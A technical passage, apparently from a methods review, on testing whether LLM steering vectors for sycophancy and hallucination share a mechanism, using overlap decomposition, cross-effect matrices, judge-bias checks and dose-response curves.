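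Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper limit on side effects for a simplified model in which activations are sums of feature directions. For a push of size δ along feature j, the part of the limit that depends on the push is proportional to

δ² Σ (f_j·f_k)²

where the sum runs over all the other features k. With δ = 5, a single feature at a cosine of 0.6 contributes 25 × 0.36 = 9. A thousand features at a cosine of only 0.02 contribute 25 × 0.40 = 10. Sycophancy steering could therefore affect hallucination through many small overlaps that no comparison of two vectors would show. The formula gives a ceiling, however, and the real effect may be far below it.

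Later layers can also use the activation along one direction to compute what they add along another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) defines two directions as representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged. Orthogonality does not guarantee this independence.

### Splitting one direction into two parts

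The company can learn more by dividing a into a part along b and a part at right angles to it:

a = 0.6b + 0.8u

Here u is a unit vector orthogonal to b. Steering with 5a is the same as adding 3b and 4u together. The "shared part" of a is therefore nothing more than b at 60% strength. For small pushes, the effects on hallucination add up in the same way:

effect of a = 0.6 × (effect of b) + 0.8 × (effect of u)

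If only the shared part moves hallucination, a has 60% of the effect of b at equal strength. The company then needs to test whether b also raises sycophancy. If it does, and u raises neither trait, a single axis moves both traits. If b doesn't change sycophancy and u raises it, a is a mixture of a sycophancy direction and some of the hallucination direction.

If the orthogonal part also raises hallucination, a has more than 60% of the effect of b. Either sycophancy itself or a shared mechanism could produce this result. Suppose that m, the confidence direction from the earlier example, drives both behaviours. Subtracting 0.6b from a removes only 60% of a's component along m, so u, the orthogonal part scaled to unit length, would still have half the effect of a.

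If neither part changes hallucination, b doesn't either. In that case b detects hallucination without steering it, and overlap with b is no evidence about behaviour. Steering too weakly would give the same result, so the company should first confirm that b changes hallucination at full strength.

The effects of the two parts can also cancel. Suppose m affects neither behaviour, while p drives sycophancy and q drives hallucination. Adding a then has no effect on hallucination. The shared part raises hallucination because it is a scaled-down copy of b, and the orthogonal part lowers it by the same amount. A researcher who tested only the shared part could wrongly conclude that the sycophancy direction drives hallucination.

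Feng and colleagues tested nervous and careless, a pair whose cosine (0.601) is almost exactly the company's, in a model they had not fine-tuned. The nervous vector at strength 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The careless vector at strength 1 raised the carelessness score to 83.8.

If the two vectors are about equally long, the shared part of the nervous vector at strength 2 is equivalent to the careless vector at strength 1.2. That part alone should have pushed carelessness above 83.8. The orthogonal part apparently cancelled most of this effect, so the overlap poorly predicted the net change in carelessness.

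Kelkar and colleagues split their role vectors in the same way and warn against treating a component's length as its share of the effect, since a short component can have a large influence. The company should therefore test the two parts at equal strength as well as at their natural strengths of 3 and 4.

It should also remove the overlap from only one vector at a time. If it subtracts b's share from a and a's share from b, the remainders are not at right angles:

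(a − 0.6b)·(b − 0.6a) = 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.216 = −0.384

Each remainder has length 0.8, so their cosine is −0.384/0.64 = −0.6, and the overlap has only changed sign. Similarly, when Ha and colleagues subtracted from each of their vectors whatever it shared with the other two, the cosines between questions and interpretation went from about −0.5 to about +0.5. Removing overlap can also weaken steering, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports for personality traits.

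### When a shared part is a shared mechanism

If b raises both traits and u raises neither, that is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but one vector can also change two separate variables at once. For example, if b lies halfway between p and q, adding it raises sycophancy through one and hallucination through the other.

The company could try to separate flattery from invention by extracting one new vector from flattering answers that contain no inventions, and another from inventions in answers to neutral questions. If either vector changes only one trait, b was probably a mixture. Repeated failure to separate the effects makes a single variable more likely, but can't prove that they are inseparable.

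The model must also rely on the variable in ordinary use, because strong steering may create activations that never occur naturally. If it does, both behaviours should vary with the projection from prompt to prompt, and ablation should reduce both. The shared mechanism can explain the rise in the company's results only if fine-tuning also changed that variable.

A broad variable such as confidence can be a shared cause, even if it affects many other behaviours, as long as greater confidence makes the model endorse more false claims and invent more facts. If confidence only raises the judge's scores for these behaviours, the correlation comes from the measurement. The company can distinguish these cases by checking the claims in the answers against reliable sources.

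Successful steering is also weak evidence about where a behaviour originates. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using classifiers to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Ordinary steering worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there.

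The researchers then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and random sets often did as well as the selected one. Among 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough to match fine-tuning across all the heads. So even if steering at some point succeeds, the company can't infer that the model normally controls both traits there. The result doesn't imply that any random vector will work, because trained edits are more powerful than adding a difference in means.

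### Many vectors with the same effect

Steering results don't identify a unique direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base their proof on the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the model's output scores for possible next tokens respond to small changes in the activation. For a small push, the scores change by αJv. If some vector n has no effect on them, so that Jn = 0, then

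J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

If Jn = 0, the vectors v and v + n have the same effect. The vectors n that satisfy this condition make up the null space of J. If the null space contains one nonzero vector, it contains infinitely many, since it also contains every multiple of that vector.

The company's cosine of 0.6 can therefore change without any change in steering. Let n be a unit vector in the null space, at right angles to both a and b. Adding n to both vectors raises their cosine to (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, while adding n to a and subtracting it from b lowers the cosine to (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2. Steering is the same in both cases. In practice, the examples determine which vector the company gets, but inactive components that differ between the examples become part of the vector and can raise or lower the cosine.

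The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. It also relies on a linear approximation, which is less accurate when steering is strong, and on J having a lower rank than the number of activation dimensions. J may not strictly meet this rank condition, because models have far more possible tokens than activation dimensions. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. It is therefore safer to conclude that many vectors have nearly the same effect.

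The experiments support the narrower claim that a trait score can fail to distinguish between vectors, even when those vectors change the output in other ways. That is still a problem for the company, which relies on trait scores. In a Llama and a Qwen model, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits. The trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. However, when the orthogonal vectors were as long as the steering vectors, they moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as steering did, whereas vectors in the null space would not have moved them at all.

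### What each explanation predicts

In the table, A is the sycophancy direction and B is the hallucination direction. The predictions are for small pushes and for changes beyond those from a matched random control. They refer to real behaviour, such as claims that a fact-checker has confirmed are invented. Each row assumes that its explanation is the only link between the traits.

The table has two rows for separate mechanisms. In one, the vectors overlap only in a feature that affects neither behaviour. In the other, each vector contains some of both active features. The rows for one-way causation, correlated readout and drift also assume that the vectors overlap only in an inactive feature.

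Adding B is the best way to tell a shared mechanism from sycophancy causing hallucination. Mixed vectors are harder to rule out because they give the same results as a shared mechanism in every column except the one for the orthogonal part. The table doesn't distinguish between correlated readout, separate mechanisms with an inactive overlap, and drift. To tell those three apart, the company needs checked facts and a neutral fine-tune.

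Within a column, cells with the same letter predict the same result. The three cells marked (c) agree only in part, in that they all allow for no change.

| Explanation | Adding A: hallucination | Adding B: sycophancy | Subtracting A: hallucination | Adding the orthogonal part of A: hallucination | Ablating A after training: hallucination | Blocking A during training: rise in hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
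| Shared mechanism | rises (a) | rises (a) | falls (a) | no change or a smaller rise (c) | falls (a) | smaller (a) |
| Sycophancy causes hallucination | rises (a) | no change (b) | falls (a) | rise, fall or no change (c) | falls (a) | smaller (a) |
| Correlated readout | no change (b) | no change (b) | no change (b) | falls (b) | no change (b) | unchanged (b) |
| Separate mechanisms, inactive overlap | no change (b) | no change (b) | no change (b) | falls (b) | no change (b) | unchanged (b) |
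| Separate mechanisms, mixed vectors | rises (a) | rises (a) | falls (a) | no change or a fall (c) | falls (a) | smaller (a) |
| Drift or general damage | no change (b) | no change (b) | no change (b) | falls (b) | no change (b) | unchanged (b) |

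## Adding one trait's direction and measuring the other trait

To test whether its sycophancy direction affects hallucination, the company adds the direction while the model answers questions, then scores the answers for both traits. It repeats the test with the hallucination direction. The two runs give four measurements, one for each direction's effect on each trait.

### The experiment in both directions

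The prompts need to give the model a chance to show both traits. A question about boiling an egg gives it little reason to flatter anyone or invent a source, so steering could seem to have no effect. A better prompt has a user proudly present an essay about an obscure battle and ask for further reading. But the prompt shouldn't ask for either behaviour, or the model may show it without steering.

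Each direction must also raise its own trait, or its failure to change the other one means nothing.

Suppose that adding the sycophancy direction raises sycophancy by 30 points and hallucination by 20. If both directions work only through one shared variable, and each trait changes in proportion to that variable, hallucination always moves two thirds as far as sycophancy. Adding enough of the hallucination direction to raise hallucination by 30 points must then raise sycophancy by 45.

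The general rule follows in one step. Write M_AB for the effect of adding direction A on trait B. If adding A changes the shared variable by x_A, and trait B responds to it with strength s_B, then M_AB = x_A·s_B. The other three effects have the same form, so

M_AA × M_BB = M_AB × M_BA

In the example, 30 × 30 = 20 × 45. If sycophancy had risen by 5 points instead of 45, at least one direction would also have to act through something else, though the traits could still share part of their mechanism. The rule holds only for small pushes, because scores flatten out near the ends of the scale.

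The company should run the experiment in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If a link appears only in the fine-tuned model, training created or strengthened it. A link that appears in both models existed before fine-tuning, which may or may not have used it.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, without fine-tuning. Their list of 67 behaviours includes correcting a user's false belief and keeping claims within the available evidence, roughly the opposites of the company's two traits.

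For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They accepted a direction only if steering with it moved the behaviour's own score the right way, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable directions in the three models. They still measured how all 67 behaviours responded.

The 96 test prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each direction, the researchers found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text didn't degenerate. They chose five evenly spaced strengths within it and generated four answers per prompt at each. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated each answer on each behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. Each score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

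They then fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt. When they steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j on prompt p, the slope was

β_ijp = Σ(α − ᾱ)s_jp / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the steering strength, ᾱ is its average, s_jp is the score for behaviour j, and the sums run over the 20 answers. The average slope over all prompts is the entry M_ij of the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying this slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score.

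They tested more than 3,000 entries per model, so at the usual 5% threshold at least 150 would look significant by chance even if steering had no side effects. To correct for this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k results. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted effects should then be false positives.

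After this correction, 33% of the tested pairs still showed an effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but a few were far larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward clear explanations of its policies raised initiative by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

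The choice of which behaviour to measure alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the choice of which behaviour to steer. Some behaviours evidently move under almost any steering, much as some traits drift under almost any fine-tuning. If hallucination is one of them, its response to the sycophancy direction is not specific to that direction. The company should therefore also steer with several unrelated trait directions and check whether hallucination rises less than it does under the sycophancy direction.

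### Effects with opposite signs

Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes caveats among other things, but filling an answer with caveats leaves less room for substance.

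Ong and colleagues retested these pairs by requiring each effect to hold up on its own. All 39 pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen, so measurement noise can't explain most of them.

If a single shared variable drives both traits, the effects of small pushes satisfy M_AA × M_BB = M_AB × M_BA. When each direction raises its own trait, the left side is positive, so the two cross-effects must have the same sign. If the company finds opposite signs, it can reject the simplest version of a shared mechanism. Finding the same sign would be weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, since two mixed vectors can also produce it.

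The results are harder to interpret when only one of the two directions affects the other trait. If adding the sycophancy direction raises hallucination but adding the hallucination direction doesn't change sycophancy, sycophancy may be causing hallucination. But sycophancy may also have stayed the same because the prompts gave the model nothing to agree with, or because it was already near the top of its scale.

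Cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly. On held-out behaviours, it explained at most 19% of the variance. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but which version was best differed between models, so the researchers could identify it only after measuring the effects. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with how steering changed refusal.

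### A style that links many behaviours

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's cross-effect matrix. It ran from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching to punchy writing and minimal answers, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. After putting all behaviours on a common scale, they estimated that the matrix had about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled its entries.

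An axis like this can be mistaken for a link between two particular traits. Suppose one in ten of the model's factual claims is invented, with or without steering. An answer with five claims then has a 41% chance of containing at least one invention, and an answer with fifteen has a 79% chance. If adding the sycophancy direction lengthens answers from five claims to fifteen, the model's hallucination score could almost double even though each claim is as reliable as before. Adding the hallucination direction could likewise produce longer answers with more room for praise.

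Elaboration would then count as a mechanism shared by sycophancy and hallucination, but dozens of other behaviours would share it too. The company might do better to shorten the answers than to remove a supposed link between the two traits.

The judge might also just be giving longer answers higher scores. To check, Ong and colleagues used unsteered answers to estimate how each score depended on length, subtracted that effect from the steered scores and recalculated the slopes. The main pattern was at least as dominant as before. Overlapping rubrics can't explain the 64%, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern in the scores explained no more than 10% of their variance.

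Even so, the directions that moved behaviour most along the elaboration axis also changed answer length most (correlation of at least 0.93). The most likely explanation is that steering changes how much content the model includes, and the judge responds to that content.

Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects were due more to other patterns than to the axis, and at least 80% kept their sign after the researchers removed the axis. The company can test its own pair of traits by steering with an unrelated direction, such as initiative, until the answers are as long as they are under sycophancy steering. It can then compare the share of false claims in the two sets of answers. If that share rises only under sycophancy steering, elaboration alone doesn't explain the increase.

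### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and used them to fit two things. The first was a linear probe for each behaviour, a vector r_j that estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. The second was a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

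M̂_ij = (Wv_i)·r_j

W maps the steering direction v_i to the later layer, where the probe for behaviour j measures how strongly the result would resemble that behaviour. Unlike a cosine, the forecast can change when i and j are swapped, because it uses a steering direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one.

The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had withheld. For a newly steered behaviour, the forecast side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ones, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would have reached only 0.83 to 0.91.

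Among the tenth of effects that the new method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity got the sign right in 66% to 75% of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, and the differences between the two methods were within sampling error.

The method was also poor at finding the largest effects. Its predictions for the five behaviours that steering would change most were in the true top tenth 25% to 34% of the time. The behaviours that had moved most under other steering directions were in the top tenth 42% to 54% of the time.

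In a comparison that bears directly on the company's internal scores, the researchers replaced the predicted shift Wv_i with the shift they observed while steering, and applied the same probes. The correlation with measured behaviour was still only 0.33 to 0.45. Even with the true change in activations, probes trained on ordinary text only weakly predicted what the steered model would write. The company could use such forecasts to decide which traits to test first, but it would still need to run the experiment.

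### Removing the overlap before steering

If overlap between directions causes the side effects, making the directions perpendicular should reduce those effects. Several teams have tried this on personality traits, again in models they had not fine-tuned.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares three sets of traits in three model families. It measures independence by effective rank, which is roughly the number of separate directions a set of vectors spans, and reports it as a percentage of the maximum. Vectors for the Big Five and Myers–Briggs personality frameworks scored 97% to 99%, while those for an improvised list of traits scored 85%. Removing the overlap between vectors hardly changed the models' behaviour.

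The choice of framework can't be the whole explanation, because *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also uses the Big Five and reports a cosine of 0.68 between openness and extraversion. Making all five directions perpendicular weakened steering substantially, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that the traits rely on shared components that the model needs for coherent text. Those components could belong to a shared mechanism, but removing the overlap between two mixed vectors would also weaken them.

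Three of the same researchers ran a more detailed follow-up test in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026). They steered a Llama and a Mistral model along the original Big Five directions and along five modified versions. The strictest symmetric version reduced every cosine between directions almost to zero. They report the difference in score between adding and subtracting a direction, on a scale from 1 to 5.

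In Llama, openness differed by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5 with the original openness direction, and by 2.9 and −3.0 with the perpendicular version. Steering remained about as strong, unlike in the earlier paper, and so did the main side effect, the change in neuroticism.

The researchers conclude that perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent behaviour. This is correct, but their test is weaker than it appears, because the symmetric method makes the new vectors perpendicular to each other and not to the old ones. For the company's two unit vectors, with a cosine of 0.6, it would give

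a' = 1.186a − 0.395b

b' = 1.186b − 0.395a

Although the cosine between a' and b' is 0, a'·b = 1.186 × 0.6 − 0.395 ≈ 0.32, so the new sycophancy vector keeps about half of its overlap with the original hallucination direction. Some of the side effect should therefore remain even if overlap was its only cause. The company can avoid this problem by modifying only one vector, as in the split of a into 0.6b and 0.8u.

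Bhandari and colleagues also tried a method closer to this, which takes the traits in order and removes each vector's overlap with the earlier ones. In Llama, the effect of the agreeableness direction on conscientiousness fell from 2.8 to 0.7, but the effect of the neuroticism direction on agreeableness did not shrink (−3.1 before, −3.4 after). The method also reversed two directions. For example, adding the "conscientiousness" vector lowered conscientiousness by 3 points. Researchers who edit a direction should therefore check that it still raises its own trait.

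The questions may also have affected the size of these side effects. The fractions in the results suggest that the judge scored all five traits on answers to the target trait's questions, of which there were only eight to ten. If so, it scored neuroticism from answers about subjects like curiosity and art, which gave it little direct evidence.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) steer several traits at once by fitting each new direction on activations that the previous directions have already shifted. This is meant to stop the directions from interfering with each other, and it could do so whether or not the traits share a mechanism.

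### When the judge supplies the link

Using the same judge to score both traits can make them look linked when they aren't. Suppose the judge gives flattering answers higher hallucination scores, adding 3 points for every 10 points of sycophancy. Steering that raises sycophancy by 30 points will then raise the hallucination score by 9, even if the answers contain no new fabrications. If the judge also gives answers with fabrications higher sycophancy scores, steering toward either trait will raise the other's score, as a shared mechanism predicts.

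Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a general impression influences ratings that should be separate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for it in 12 language models marking student essays. When a model gave several marks in one call, a general impression influenced all of them, and asking for each mark in a separate call halved the effect. Trained human markers also showed a halo effect, and there was no credible evidence that the models' effect was larger.

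The other criteria in a prompt can change a verdict even when the answer being judged stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-32B checked medical answers against a list of criteria, once with all the criteria together and once with each separately. The full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Repeating the same call changed almost nothing, so randomness was not the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for a similar reason, and the company should do the same.

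Scoring each trait in a separate call does not fully solve the problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria on a popular benchmark, which included correctness, safety and style. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of models, and the researchers concluded that joint scoring was not the cause. Some of the correlation may be real, since a better model can be better in several ways. But a judge biased toward a confident tone can raise the scores for both traits even when it scores them in separate calls.

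Ong and colleagues scored each behaviour separately and had a second judge, from another model family, rate a subset of the answers. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Because the second judge rated only a subset, all three matrices depend on the first judge's scores.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and exceeded 0.70, the threshold they had set, for only four behaviours. This is another reason to check the model's claims against reliable sources. The company should also keep the judge's version fixed, because Sunkavalli found that switching to a newer version of a model could shift marks by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

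### Random directions and missing effects

As a control, Ong and colleagues also steered with random directions. These changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, compared with the median effect of 0.20 to 0.25. However, the control covered just six combinations with one random seed, and random directions can have larger effects, as Kelkar and colleagues' Qwen results showed.

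The company should therefore use many random directions, at the same layer and with the same length as its sycophancy vector. If the sycophancy vector raises hallucination more than each of 99 random directions, the p-value is 1/100. This would rule out a generic disturbance as the cause. It would not rule out that the vector raises hallucination by making answers more expansive, because random directions rarely do that, so the unrelated trait directions are still needed as a second control.

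To build their matrix, Ong and colleagues treated every non-significant entry as zero, but some of those pairs may have weak links. The smallest effect they could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, which corresponds to 3 or 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could have missed weaker effects.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering one form of sycophancy barely changed the other. To support a conclusion like this, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The usual version then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is above the negative margin and one of whether it is below the positive margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins.

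Suppose the company treats effects smaller than 5 points as negligible and finds that adding the hallucination direction raises sycophancy by 2 points on 96 prompts, with a standard error of 2. The 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3, so the effect is not significant, but the company can't call it negligible. With four times as many prompts, the standard error would fall to about 1. If the estimate stayed at 2, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 3.6. The effect would then be just distinguishable from zero, but the company could conclude that it was too small to matter.

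Ong and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether similarity to the refusal direction predicts a change in refusal. Their data ruled out the moderate positive correlation that a useful safety check would need. But with about 50 steering directions per model, an equivalence test couldn't confirm that the correlation was within 0.2 of zero. The company should choose its equivalence margin before seeing the results and use enough prompts to give the test a realistic chance of confirming equivalence.

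## How the effects change with steering strength

Suppose the company adds its sycophancy direction at one strength, and both sycophancy and hallucination rise. That result doesn't show whether hallucination would also rise under weaker steering, or whether the answers had already started to become incoherent. To find out, the company can repeat the test at many strengths and plot each score against strength, which gives a dose-response curve.

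Ong and colleagues fitted straight lines, which was reasonable because the scores departed only slightly from a line at steering strengths that left the text intact. Over a wider range of strengths, curves can bend, flatten or reverse.

### Drawing the curves

The company plots sycophancy, hallucination and coherence against steering strength, including zero and some negative values. It should also plot the share of answers that have broken down completely, because an average coherence of 70 could mean that every answer is slightly clumsy or that 30% are gibberish. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports the shares of degenerate and off-topic answers alongside the rate of the target behaviour at every strength. The random controls also need their own curves, because steering in any direction disturbs the model more as the strength increases.

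Comparing two effects at a single steering strength can be misleading. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models towards or away from refusing requests, and compared the effects in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents. The study covered one trait in two settings, not two traits, but the problem is the same. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In one Qwen model, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. If agents need less steering than chat, the ratio is large while only the agents have responded, and close to 1 once both effects have levelled off.

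Pinto therefore compares the strengths at which the two curves reach half their full effect, and requires at least five strengths, covering a fourfold range, with some on each side of the halfway point. The comparison can still fail when the generated text becomes incoherent. In an OLMo model, the agent response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43. The fitted curve followed the fall instead of the rise and put the halfway point at 37, which made the agent seem much harder to steer than the chat model. The raw data suggested the opposite, and Pinto excluded the case.

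### Both traits rise and level off together

This shape is what a shared mechanism would produce, but so would sycophancy causing hallucination, or a vector that mixes two active features. Levelling off together is especially weak evidence, because later layers rescale their input to a standard length. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the steering direction is a unit vector at right angles to it. After steering with strength α and rescaling, the component along the direction is

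α/√(100 + α²)

This is 0.45 at α = 5, 0.71 at 10, 0.89 at 20 and 0.97 at 40. Beyond that, stronger steering hardly changes what the later layers receive, so even traits with separate mechanisms tend to level off at similar strengths.

Two traits that share a mechanism may still start rising at different steering strengths, since the shared variable might trigger sycophancy at a lower level than hallucination. A better test is to plot hallucination against sycophancy, once for each steering direction. If sycophancy is f(x) and hallucination is g(x), where x is the shared variable, each value of x gives one pair of scores. Steering with either direction only changes x, so both sets of points should fall on the same curve.

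This test extends the rule M_AA × M_BB = M_AB × M_BA beyond small pushes. Suppose the sycophancy direction produces scores of 50 for sycophancy and 30 for hallucination, while the hallucination direction produces 50 for sycophancy and 60 for hallucination. Then at least one direction must also act through something other than x. The test assumes that each direction moves x by a similar amount on every prompt, and it works only while the generated text stays coherent.

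### The other trait rises only where text quality falls

If hallucination stays flat and climbs only once coherence drops, general damage is the most likely cause. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, report an extreme case of damage that looked like a steering effect. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting formatting and style instructions from a developer and a user, and steered it towards obeying the developer. Automatic checkers recorded which instruction each answer followed. Without steering, 13.2% of the intact answers followed the developer. Steering along one direction seemed to raise the rate to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the steered answers were repetition loops.

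The researchers then counted only intact answers. With their best direction, the rate rose to 39.5% at strength 5 and 53.0% at strength 7, then levelled off before repetition became severe at strength 10. This curve is much more convincing because most of the rise came before the answers broke down.

Removing broken answers can leave a small, unrepresentative sample. Each setting produced 768 answers, so a 98.3% loss would leave about 13, probably from prompts that are unusually resistant to steering. A checker can also miss errors in intact answers. At strength 5, a user asked how to save money, and the steered model replied that the user would not be able to find any way to do so. The answer should have been in the present tense, but its future tense passed because the checker mainly looked for past-tense verbs.

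Many kinds of steering reduce text quality. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, expression of the target behaviour typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steered average appears to include the strongest settings, so it probably overstates the damage at a well-chosen strength.

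The relevance score in that study penalised hallucinations, so it would fall whenever hallucination rose. With a score like this, a real link between sycophancy and hallucination could look like general damage to the model. The company should measure coherence with a rubric that ignores whether the claims are true.

A steering test should also compare the sycophancy direction with both random directions of the same length and random directions that lower coherence by the same amount. Length alone doesn't reliably predict damage. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered five traits of a Qwen model that used tools to complete tasks. With a vector for eagerness to use tools added at 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, the model still called tools in 74% of tasks. A vector for deference, added at a different layer and only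 10.2 times the typical size, stopped tool calls altogether.

Damage may also appear at one strength and disappear at a higher one. At strength 2, the tool-use vector raised the share of tasks without any tool call from 38% to 58%. At strength 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, compared with 1.34 without steering. A researcher who tested only strength 2 would have concluded that the vector suppresses tool use.

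Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move one axis, from asking the user to acting independently. The measurements overlap, though, which could make separate mechanisms look shared. One score counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, and another counts it as deferential if the model asks at least once, so the two are exact opposites. A model that has stopped working altogether also counts as autonomous, so it helps that Yap separately counted calls to other tools. The company has a similar problem measuring hallucination, since a model that trails off after one sentence makes few claims that could be false.

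Too much steering can also make two traits appear to compete. Zeng and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors together, each at the highest strength they tested. In 40 of 171 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than under their own vector alone. The traits may conflict, or the combined steering may have been too strong. Two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add up to a vector about 1.8 times as long as either.

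### The other trait rises under both positive and negative steering

If hallucination rises whether the company adds or subtracts the sycophancy direction, disturbance is again the likely cause. Let E(α) be the change in hallucination at strength α. The company can split it into a part that reverses with the sign of the steering and a part that doesn't:

reversing part = (E(α) − E(−α))/2

symmetric part = (E(α) + E(−α))/2

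Suppose hallucination rises by 14 points at strength 4 and by 6 points at −4. The part of the effect that reverses with the steering direction is 4 points, and the part that is the same in both directions is 10, so most of the increase at strength 4 doesn't depend on the direction.

When the steering strength α is small, the reversing part of the effect grows in proportion to α and the symmetric part in proportion to α². Pinto cites a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, in a simplified model, steering's effect on how well the model predicts its training text is also proportional to α² when α is small. This suggests that weak steering should do little general damage, so a side effect that appears even at low strength is more likely to be specific to the steering direction.

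In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reversal this way. Some weak steering vectors improved Gemma-2-2B's score on a general knowledge test, and reversing them removed the improvement or pushed the score below its unsteered level. The gains therefore depended on the vectors' direction and were not a general effect of small disturbances.

A symmetric response can still come from the target trait. Subtracting sycophancy might make the model contradict users who are right, which would require inventing facts to support its objections. A floor on the hallucination score can also produce false symmetry. If the score starts at 3 points, it might rise by 20 under positive steering but can fall by at most 3 under negative steering. The formula would then give a symmetric part of at least 8.5, even if the underlying effects were equal and opposite.

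### One trait is at its floor or ceiling

A flat curve may mean that the trait doesn't respond to steering, or that its score is already near the limit of the scale. Feng and colleagues found that their vector for dependability barely changed the score when applied positively, from 93.5 to 93.7 at strength 1 and 92.7 at strength 2. The vector's effect was clear only with negative steering, which lowered the score to 68.9 at strength −1.

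This limits what can be concluded from the 53-trait audit by Zeng and colleagues, who steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at strengths from 0 to 2.5. Nine traits of a good digital agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, gained an average of 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b, while general traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, gained an average of 21.4 and 11.3. The researchers conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's default behaviour.

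The researchers call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points, so the finding that natural traits barely respond is partly true by definition. A trait that starts at 95 also cannot gain more than 5 points. They didn't systematically test negative strengths, which could have distinguished a trait that can't move from one that is already at its maximum. They also calculated each gain from only the lowest and highest strengths, averaged over several layers, so a trait that rose at moderate strength and fell back as the text broke down would seem to barely respond.

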